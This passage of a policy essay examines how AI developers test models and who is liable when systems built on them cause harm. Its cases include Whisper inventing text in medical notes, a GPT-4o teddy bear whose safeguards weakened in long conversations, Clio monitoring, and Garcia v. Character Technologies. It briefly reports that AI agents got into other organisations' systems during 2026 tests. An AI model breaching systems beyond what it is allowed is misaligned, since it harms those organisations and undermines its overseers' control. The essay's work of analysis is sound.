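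Test results depend on details such as the number of attempts allowed. Anthropic reported results within five attempts on a virology test, OpenAI within twelve on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind made between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 23% in five attempts, 46% in twelve and 92% in fifty. Three developers could publish those figures for equally capable models, and a reader who did not know the number of attempts might think one model was four times as dangerous as another.

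More recent announcements have included some of this information. OpenAI gave one-attempt and four-attempt scores for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench and reported what experts could do with the model when its production safeguards were off. ARC Prize now labels the results from its two harnesses and reports them separately because, it says, they measure different things. Developers could easily do the same. If they published the scaffold, tools, number of attempts and budget beside each score, builders could see how far the tested system differs from their own.

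### What a model-level result supports

Test results carry over best to systems built on a model when they show that the model can do something. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-defended web browsers. That finding holds whatever customers build, but whether a particular product exposes the ability depends partly on its filters and other safeguards. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing the whole system as well as the underlying model.

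Failure carries over to other systems much less reliably, because it concerns only the systems that the developer tried. A product can do worse than the developer's test or much better. In an experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.42 without the verification scaffold and 2.00 with it. This result contradicts their proposal that evidence from a lower level, such as a model's answers to fixed prompts, provides "only an upper bound" for claims about a deployed system.

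Rankings deserve some trust when the same model leads in several different scaffolds, but little when it leads in only one. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points in the official harness, but that lead disappeared when OpenAI changed the settings.

Builders can use a developer's results to decide what to look for when testing whether their own products are fit for use. If the developer finds that its model confuses two drugs with similar names, the makers of medical tools should test for that confusion first. They cannot assume that their tools will have the same error rate as the model, and they still need to run the test if the developer found no errors. Thousands of builders can rely on one developer's test of the most the model can do, provided the developer tried hard to find that limit and described how, but they still need to test whether their own products work.

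Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend replacing claims like "this model is aligned" with statements that name the model, the scaffold, the context and the score. The same form would suit claims about capability. For example, a developer might report that its model, with a command line and twelve attempts at each target, broke into none of 50 practice networks. A hospital that read this would learn something about the risk from criminals who use the model, and would not mistake the result for evidence about allergies.

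## Whether developers can foresee uses they did not plan

To test a model in a scaffold like a customer's, a developer needs some idea of what its customers will build. When a product built on a model goes wrong, the model's developer often replies that it never intended that use. This reply can mean four different things, most of which do not excuse the developer from testing.

Sometimes nobody imagined the use, as with the hypothetical start-up that lets a model bargain over farmers' irrigation water. Developers can't write a test for a product nobody has thought of, and penalizing them for failing to do so would only punish bad luck. They can still look for unexpected uses. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends consulting the people a system might affect, which can reveal unanticipated uses, and field-testing how people ordinarily use it. It is a position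 paper, so it doesn't measure how many unexpected uses these methods find.

More often, the developer could have foreseen the kind of use but not the details. A company that releases a speech recogniser may never have heard of a particular medical start-up, but it knows that doctors dictate notes. Although it cannot test the start-up's product, it could reasonably be required to test the recogniser for faults that would matter in any medical product.

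In other cases, a developer forbids a use but knows that people do it anyway. Enforcing the ban would leave little to test, while an unenforced ban mostly shows that the developer foresaw the danger. The duty to test could depend on what a competent developer could foresee, regardless of what this one wrote down. Otherwise, it might punish honest warnings, since a developer that wrote nothing would look more innocent.

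Finally, developers permit and make money from some uses they did not plan. The case for a duty to test is strongest for these uses, because developers can include the cost of testing in their prices and turn away customers who will not cooperate.

### Whisper in the consulting room

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Whisper* page, which copies parts of OpenAI's original description of the model, warns that transcripts may include text that nobody spoke. It advises against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges users to test it in their own setting first. It also says that nobody can restrict a released model to its intended uses. The warning is only advice, since Whisper's licence permits commercial use.

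Medical companies used Whisper anyway. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool. Its maker, Nabla, estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Nabla knew that Whisper could invent text, said it was addressing the problem, and required doctors to edit and approve each note. But the tool erased the recordings, so doctors could not check a note against what the patient had said.

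The best-known measurements of text invented by Whisper come from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of interviews into 13,140 clips averaging about ten seconds. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can leave long pauses in speech. The researchers ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tends to change between runs while correct text stays the same, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked those clips by hand.

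Invented text was confirmed in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a false health condition or a made-up website. One transcript added a "blood-soaked stroller" to a speaker's sentence about rescuing a father and a cat. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times a clip was transcribed.

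In December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text for 12 of the 187 clips. Speech recognisers from five rival companies invented none on the same clips, but the comparison is biased in their favour because the team had picked the clips on which Whisper failed. Schellmann worked on both the study and the investigation, so they are not independent, but later research has confirmed the fault.

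OpenAI had good reason to expect medical use. Doctors were using speech recognition before Whisper existed, and the warning about high-risk domains suggests that OpenAI had such uses in mind. By late November 2023, an update let users skip silence at the start of a recording to reduce invented text, so Whisper's maintainers had connected the fault with silence.

A very simple test would have exposed it. The tester gives Whisper recordings that contain no speech and counts every transcript that is not blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which a later version, large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. On a different set of recordings, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88%, and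 cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. Even at the lower of the two original rates, and if the recordings are independent, the chance that ten of them would expose the fault is

1 − (1 − 0.403)¹⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A tester using ordinary speech, which triggers the fault in 1.4% of clips, would need about 210 clips for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

OpenAI could have run the silence test before release without consulting any doctors, and Nabla could have run it before selling anything. OpenAI disclosed the fault but gave no rate. A builder cannot tell from "may include" whether to expect invented text in 1 out of every 100 silent recordings or in 40.

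The silence test would not have shown how often a finished medical note contains an invented drug. That rate depends on Nabla's fine-tuning, on whether the summary drops the invented sentence, and on whether the doctor notices it. Only Nabla and its customers could measure the rate, and only with the recordings. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press.

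Other developers now have reason to run the silence test too. Some have trained their own models on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, and those models may have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other speech recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that should have produced none, although Koenecke and colleagues had believed in 2024 that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

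### A teddy bear running on GPT-4o

Talking toys are a clearer example of a use that a developer permits. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI chatbot toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. They tested three of the toys in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. The fourth could not keep an internet connection.

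Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, did worst. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and with that model it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In short exchanges it usually steered away from sex after offering a little information, but in long ones it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the testers had not mentioned. Kumma's owners can also choose a different model, and the detailed instructions for lighting a match came from one made by the French company Mistral.

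The other two toys performed better. Miko 3, a small robot, usually retained nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations were dull but had little chance to drift. The toymakers' own decisions clearly mattered, which supports the view that builders should test their products.

But OpenAI knew that toy makers were using its models and that its safeguards had a weakness. It had announced a partnership with the toy company Mattel earlier in 2025, and that August it said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It told PIRG that its policies required companies to keep minors safe and that it monitored its services for violations. It also said that nobody under 13 was permitted to use its models, which is hard to reconcile with supplying them to companies that make teddy bears.

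A developer could have looked for this fault by telling GPT-4o to act as a friendly bear for small children and having a second model play a child whose questions drift towards forbidden subjects. It could then have read the last part of each long conversation. The developer would not have had Kumma's exact prompt, but it could easily have written a substitute. In March 2026 PIRG built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three developers' platforms, in less than 15 minutes each, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. FoloToy, which had the real bear, could have run a better test.

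Within days of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (Michigan Public, 2025), and FoloToy stopped selling the bear, Kumma. The company then changed the toy after an internal safety audit, according to Combs (2025). By December, Kumma was on sale again and no longer taught children to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

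PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next report, in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, and their filters weakened as the conversations went on. The bunny had also failed a year earlier, when Alilo said it was carrying out a rigorous review. Six days after the report, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests show they are safe.

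After OpenAI's suspension, one bear improved, but the same fault turned up in other companies' toys. A developer that sells toymakers access to its model could do more by testing the model in long conversations, telling toymakers what it found, and supplying only those whose toys pass a similar test. It could write that condition into its contracts without waiting for a law.

Such a test would not catch everything that makes a toy unsuitable. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rated the risk of three toys "Unacceptable", partly because their design encourages emotional attachment. One of them, Miko 3, had done fairly well when PIRG asked it about sex and knives. The toymaker largely decides how strongly a toy is designed to keep a child playing, so the toymaker should test for it.

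### How developers find out what people build

The easiest way for developers to learn about uses they did not plan is to ask customers what they intend to build. When PIRG signed up for access to models in its March 2026 test, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic information such as an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism. Only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to build and whether it was for minors. Customers can lie, but sellers advertise some uses publicly. PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on leading models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Some of the advertisements may be false, but a developer could find them by searching online shops for its own name.

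A developer that hosts its model can also study conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does so without people reading the raw text:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and a description for each group.
4. Another check removes groups that are too small or whose descriptions still contain private information.
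5. Staff browse the remaining groups, from broad headings down to narrow topics.

Clio identified the correct categories with 94% accuracy on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects Anthropic already knew. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Anthropic's staff can use Clio, which groups similar conversations, without knowing in advance what they are looking for. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, they used Clio to look for risks they had not anticipated in earlier tests. Grouping conversations also exposes abuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and the staff traced them to a coordinated operation.

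Most abuse monitoring depends on classifiers, programs that flag conversations likely to break the rules. Anthropic compared its classifiers with Clio and found that the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about role play with sensitive themes. Some of the others may not have broken a rule, but developers can use this kind of comparison to decide where to look for violations their classifiers missed.

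Reports from outside can reach a developer late. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry on OpenAI's Whisper that repeats what Koenecke and her colleagues had already announced, so OpenAI could have learned nothing new from it. Users also complain directly. After the Associated Press investigation, one user asked on OpenAI's discussion board whether the next model would invent less text, and had received no answer when Healthcare IT News published *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*.

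### Choosing what to test

The 25,000 deployment contexts counted earlier are much less daunting when a developer knows how people use its model. In a sample of a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot in 2024, web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10%, and writing, research and education each accounted for between 6% and 10%. These categories are broad, and the figures cover only individual users at a time when agents were new, so they are a rough guide to what businesses build today.

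Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of the 25,000 contexts account for 80% of use. The developer could test those 200 and add 50 rare ones in which a failure would be especially serious. At the earlier estimate of $5,500 in fees per context to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, testing these 250 would cost about $1.4 million, compared with about $140 million for all 25,000. The tests would not show that any particular customer's product works, but they would find general faults in the most common uses and in rare ones where failure would be especially serious.

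To choose those contexts, the developer needs to consider both frequency and severity. A simple score multiplies them:

priority = f × h

Here f is how often the use appears in a million conversations, and h is how bad a typical failure would be, on a scale where a bug in an ordinary program counts as 1.

| Use (all figures invented) | Conversations per million, f | Severity, h | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
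| Notes on medical consultations | 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 |
| Debugging programs | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Toys for small children | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 |
| Work emails | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Control of irrigation gates | 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

This score ranks medical notes first, although debugging is 50 times as common, and irrigation last, although a single failure there would be the worst. A developer that relied on the score might never test irrigation, so it needs to reserve some places on its list for rare uses where failure would be grave.

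### What the developer cannot see

A developer may not know that rare uses of its model exist. If irrigation accounts for 5 conversations in a million, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none about it. A larger sample may not help, because Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversations, removes small groups of conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how private information can leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. Anthropic lifts that limit for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

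Some customers also have agreements that the developer will not keep their data, and Anthropic leaves these customers out of its analysis. Hospitals are among the customers most likely to want such terms. Children's conversations raise a similar difficulty. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission about AI toys, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) complained that sellers already reveal little about how they collect, share and keep children's data. A developer that stored more of what children say to make toys safer would add to that problem.

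A developer that releases a model's weights openly sees almost nothing of how people use it. People downloaded one recent version of Whisper more than 4.2 million times in a single month in 2024, but a download count does not show who was building medical software.

Resellers also hide a model's customers from its developer. Microsoft and Oracle both offered Whisper through their cloud services, so some companies could build on it without dealing with OpenAI. A developer's warnings can become weaker when resellers pass them on. Hugging Face's page recommends against using the model in high-risk domains, whereas Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large* catalogue page says only to use it there "with caution".

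### The incentive not to look

A duty limited to known uses, such as the European code's duty to match known integrations, can give developers a reason not to learn how their models are used. As PIRG's sign-up test shows, an applicant who tells Anthropic that a product is for children gives the company information to act on, while the four companies that did not ask could later say they did not know. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar incentive in red teaming, where a developer may prefer not to discover a danger it cannot remove.

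Looking for unplanned uses is cheap. At Clio's published cost, analyzing 100,000 conversations a week would cost about $2,500 a year. Developers are deterred from looking by the cost of the testing that follows, which was $1.4 million in the example above. If a rule applies only to uses a developer actually knows about, the developer can avoid these costs by not looking, while a more diligent competitor has to pay them.

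A duty to look would remove this advantage by covering whatever a reasonable search would have found. Staying ignorant would then save money only if

q × F < L + T

Looking for unplanned uses costs a developer L, and the tests that follow cost T. A developer that does not look has a probability q of being caught by a regulator and fined F. Suppose F is $30 million and L + T is between $600,000 and $3 million. If q is 10%, not looking costs $3 million on average, so looking and testing is cheaper. If q is only 2%, not looking costs $600,000 on average and is the cheaper choice.

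The duty therefore works only where a regulator can check it. Sign-up questions are easy to check, because an inspector can apply for an account with an email address and a credit card, as PIRG did. It is much harder to tell whether a developer has analysed its customers' conversations properly or run a superficial search and written a long report about it.

A badly designed duty could also make matters worse, because a developer might steer customers towards agreements under which it keeps no data, so that a search of its records finds very little. Regulators could respond by requiring those customers to declare in writing what they are building. The developer would then know, for example, that a product tells bedtime stories to three-year-olds, and it would not have to store anything the children say.

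A reasonable search for users of an open-weight model would have to cover public sources such as product announcements, online shops, incident reports and the developer's own discussion board. It could find the large users, though not every user. Nabla, for example, discussed its Whisper-based tool openly with reporters.

Diligent developers would also need some protection. If a developer finds and reports a new use, a regulator could give it a few months to test for that use before any penalty applies. A developer that searched properly and still missed the irrigation start-up would have done nothing wrong. But once it learned about the gates, it could no longer call the use unimaginable and would have to consider irrigation when it tested its next model.

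## Who answers when a system built on someone else's model does harm

A developer that expects to be held liable for harm its model causes may test the model even if no rule requires it to. But it chooses its own tests, and may learn only years later, in court, that it chose badly. A duty to test before release applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a regulator can specify the tests. Liability, however, compensates the injured person, which a regulator's fine normally does not.

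### When a lawsuit makes testing worthwhile

Suppose a model confuses two drugs with similar names, and that across all the medical products built on it this injures 20 patients a year, at $500,000 each. A test and a repair would cost the developer $2 million and prevent 80% of the injuries (all figures invented). Within the first year, the work pays for itself if

C < s × r × H

Here C is the cost of the test and repair, r is the share of the harm they prevent, H is the total harm ($10 million), and s is the share of the harm for which the developer pays. If the developer fully compensates every patient, testing saves it $8 million. If it compensates only one in ten, testing saves it $800,000, which is less than C, so the developer is better off leaving the fault alone. The developer breaks even when s is 25%.

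Several things keep s low. A patient may not know which model the hospital's tool runs on, and can rarely afford an expert to find out. A company can't pay more than it owns, so if a model helped someone cause $50 billion of damage, a developer worth $5 billion could pay for at most a tenth of it. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the severe misuse that worries people most.

Liability also depends on what the injured person has to prove. In a negligence case, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so records of sensible tests help the company. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls such records "a crucial defense". Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was, so testing is no defense, though it leaves fewer defects to cause harm.

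On 30 September 2026, several US senators from both parties sought to strengthen the incentive by calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### The component-parts rule

US courts have long had to decide who pays when one company's part goes into another company's product. Many follow section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1997 summary of case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5, a company that sells or distributes a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

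1. The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The company substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a case about a microwave oven factory in Memphis. The factory's metal presses had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. At the last press, a robot stood in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the curtain off. A worker, McArthur Davis, reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. A federal trial court rejected Davis's claims against Komatsu, which had made the presses, because they were not unreasonably dangerous when they left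 Komatsu's factory. Orii, which had drawn the layout of the line, settled.

The rule's drafters thought it would be "unjust and inefficient" to hold a component's seller liable merely because a buyer had used a sound part badly, because the seller would have to become expert enough to review products it had no role in developing. The AI Alliance raised a similar objection to making developers micromanage their customers.

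A seller participates substantially if, for example, it designs a part specifically for the buyer's product, helps change the product so the part fits, or plays a large role in choosing the part. Building to the buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does technical advice alone. The component itself can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, as Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* explains for California. A developer that knows of a serious fault in its model and doesn't disclose it may therefore be liable for failing to warn as well as for the fault.

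### Selling access, tuning and releasing weights

A developer that only sells access to its model takes no part in designing the hospital's tool, so its liability depends on whether the model is defective. Nobody has settled when a model that is sometimes wrong counts as defective. A model that gets one drug question in a hundred wrong may be the best anyone can make. Courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and test results from rival models would be natural evidence. Whisper's tendency to invent text during silence looks like a defect in the model, while the 150-word limit that made the hospital's tool drop allergies was the builder's mistake. The developer may also argue that access to a model is a service, to which product liability does not apply.

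The position changes if the developer helps tune the customer's system. If the developer's engineers pick the model, fine-tune it on medical notes and write the prompt with the builder's staff, they have probably participated substantially. The developer could then be liable for the word limit even if the model works perfectly. It could probably run a thousand sample consultations for the builder and report the errors without taking on that risk, because this is close to technical advice. Rewriting the prompt to remove the errors would be riskier. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to find faults in a customer's system but decline to help fix them, which would be of little help to the hospital.

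A developer that releases weights usually plays no part in the integration either. Releasing them for free does not clearly protect it, because section 5 covers companies in the business of "otherwise distributing" components as well as selling them. Its better defence is that somebody else changed the model. If the builder fine-tuned it or removed its safeguards, the injured person would have to show that the fault was already there. The injured person can download and test the original version, which may be impossible with a hosted model that the developer has since replaced.

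### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to apply the component-parts rule to a language model is a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. She also sued Google, where the company's two founders had worked on a language model called LaMDA.

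In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (order of 21 May 2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the component claim against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that the model underlying the app was defective because it made the characters too much like people. She also alleged that Google had first built the model, contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it, and supplied the specialised chips without which the app would not exist. The judge found this a plausible account of substantial participation. Google had moved to dismiss the claims against it, and at that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

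Under the order, Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. This limit matters to developers who publish their research. It is harder to say how the order applies to downloadable weights, because they are closer to an actual part than to an idea.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The judge relied on research by Google's own employees into the dangers of its models. A developer that had never looked for those dangers would have been safer from this claim, because careless ignorance does not count as knowledge, but not from the component claim, which requires no knowledge. Internal tests can therefore help a developer that acts on the results but hurt one that finds a danger and does nothing about it.

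The judge left open whether the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US constitution, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that it was. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That distinction could help the developer of a language model, because the model does little except output words. In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

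Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had tested that denial. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). Dawn reported that the settlements also covered lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the companies did not disclose the terms.

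Garcia is weak evidence for the prediction in Bloomberg Government's commentary that the whole AI supply chain, including foundation model developers, could end up in court after the case, though that may still happen. Google had allegedly employed the app's founders, adapted its cloud services to their company's needs and later paid for a licence in a $2.7 billion deal. A developer with 5,000 customers on a standard price list is much less involved with each of them.

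### Lawsuits in 2026

A lawsuit from March 2026 involves a more typical relationship between a developer and a builder. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, over sexual images and videos that an acquaintance of one of them had made from their photographs. Huo (2026) reports in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that the acquaintance did not use Grok. The complaint alleges that he used an unnamed app that ran on xAI's model, and that xAI licensed its technology to app makers, often abroad, in an "attempt to outsource the liability". xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

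If a court applied section 5, the teenagers might not need to prove much about the app, because a model that makes such images for any customer who asks is arguably defective in itself. xAI would have a better defence if it had supplied safeguards that the app's maker switched off, as with the light curtain in Memphis. The outcome may depend instead on a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Miller (2026) points out in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the case could test the limits of that law.

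No US court appears to have decided in 2026 whether a developer must pay for harm done by a system that an unrelated company built. The largest group of cases concerns a developer's own product. A San Francisco court began coordinating twelve lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT in February, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Those cases may help settle whether a chatbot is a product, which any claim against a developer as a component supplier needs to establish first.

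### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

The law is clearer in Europe, at least as written. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. Its definition of a component includes intangible items. The directive does not name general-purpose models, but a model inside a medical tool fits that definition well.

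The directive covers products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the old rules. A tool launched in February 2027 might contain a model released in 2025, and it is not obvious which rules would apply to the model's developer.

Suppose such a tool omits an allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient is badly hurt. The patient can sue the builder whether the fault lay in the prompt or in the model, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it integrated into its product or allowed others to integrate. If a defect in the model made the tool defective, the patient can also sue the developer. Each company can be liable for the full amount, and whichever one pays can try to recover money from the other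 under national law. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the tool's design or the builder's instructions, such as the word limit.

Control also affects how long a company remains responsible. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control. A developer that hosts its model and changes it every few months would therefore struggle to use this defence. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its maker develops or supplies it outside any commercial activity. A university that publishes model weights might qualify, but a company that gives them away to attract customers probably would not.

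The rules on evidence may encourage testing more than the other rules do. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the company, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The presumptions raise s, the share of the harm for which the developer pays in the earlier calculation.

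A company has to disclose only evidence it possesses, so one that never tested has no unfavorable results to hand over. But not testing gives it little other protection, because it can plead that the defect was undiscoverable only if the objective state of science and technology made discovery impossible. A developer that skipped a test any competent engineer could have run would fail that standard.

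Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV tool gets nothing under it, and neither does a company whose network a criminal breaks into with a model's help. The European Commission withdrew a different proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, including some that product liability does not cover.

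Calls for a replacement grew after AI agents got into other organisations' systems during developers' tests in 2026. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast from October, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, are worried about gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act already covers the risks from autonomous agents. The Act may well let the Commission punish a careless developer, but that doesn't compensate a business that an agent has hacked. Product liability law wouldn't either, because businesses cannot claim under it, and a developer could argue that a model still in testing was not yet on the market.

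### What contracts can and cannot shift

Developers also try to shift the risk to builders by contract. A use policy forbids certain products, such as toys for young children. A disclaimer states that the developer does not guarantee the model's output. An indemnity is stronger because it requires the builder to reimburse the developer if somebody sues.

These terms can bind the two companies, but the patient never agreed to them. In Europe, no contract can limit a company's liability to an injured person under the directive. In the United States, a contract between a developer and a builder does not ordinarily take away a stranger's right to sue. Terms can fail to bind even a company's own users. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok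 User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

An indemnity also protects the developer only up to the amount that the company giving it can pay. If a court holds the developer and a twelve-person builder jointly liable for $20 million to a patient, and the builder has only $1 million, the developer has to pay the other $19 million. A developer that understood this would ask a medical company for proof of insurance or test results before supplying it with a model.

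Contracts can weaken a developer's incentive to fix its model. If a large insured builder agrees to pay for every claim, including those caused by the model, the developer saves little by fixing it. The directive lets a builder waive its right to recover money from the maker of a defective software component if that maker is a small company. That makes sense for a start-up that could not otherwise find a customer. National law determines whether a waiver in favour of a large developer would be valid.

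### The company that can prevent the harm most cheaply

One way to judge all these rules is to ask whether they make the company that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost pay for it. That company will then take the precaution whenever it costs less than the harm. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this argument famous around 1970, mostly with road accidents in mind.

For a flaw in the model, the cheapest preventer is usually the developer, because one repair helps every builder. Let d be the cost of that repair, b the cost to one builder of guarding against the flaw, and n the number of builders who would need to. The developer can prevent the harm more cheaply if

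d < n × b

Suppose stopping the model from confusing the two drug names would cost the developer $3 million, and each medical builder could add a check against a drug list for $20,000 (these figures are also invented). With more than 150 builders, it would be cheaper for the developer to fix the model. For example, 400 builders would spend a total of $8 million on checks. Fifty builders would spend only $1 million, so it would make more sense for the developer to warn them.

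The system builder is almost always liable for a flaw in the integration. The maker of the hospital's tool could lengthen the word limit and rerun its tests for perhaps $5,000. To catch such mistakes, the developer would have to inspect all 5,000 of its customers' products, which would cost $50 million at $10,000 each. If the developer helped design the integration, it could have caught the mistake about as cheaply as the builder, and it is also liable under section 5.

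One weakness of this argument is that courts seldom know what these precautions would have cost. Another is that a builder that expects the developer to pay for every flaw in the model has less reason to check for confused drug names, even when the check is cheap. The European rule handles the second problem fairly well. The patient can collect from the builder first, and the builder then has to recover the money from the developer, so both have a reason to check for flaws.

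The argument is harder to apply when the harm comes from a combination of parts, as with the workplace chatbot's false crisis reports. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while the business that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. Courts could weigh the same factors. If a builder switches to a new model and the instruction to flag doubtful doses stops working, the builder could have found out by repeating its own tests. But if the developer replaced the hosted model without telling anyone, the simplest precaution was an email announcing the change, which only the developer could have sent.

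## Whether tests and results can pass between developers and system builders

Emailing system builders about a model update takes almost no effort, and it can stop a hospital from relying on tests of a model it no longer uses. Developers could also share their test code, task sets, grading methods, advice on elicitation, a list of the model's known failures, and documentation of the model. Builders could send back descriptions of their systems, incident reports, and the results of tests in their own deployment contexts.

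A shared test still leaves builders with a lot of work. If 400 companies need a good test of medical note-taking, and it costs $200,000 to write and $40,000 to adapt to one product (all figures invented), sharing it cuts the total cost from $80 million to $16.2 million. Adaptation accounts for $16 million of the remaining cost, and the developer cannot do that work for the companies without their software and data.

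### Tools that both sides can use

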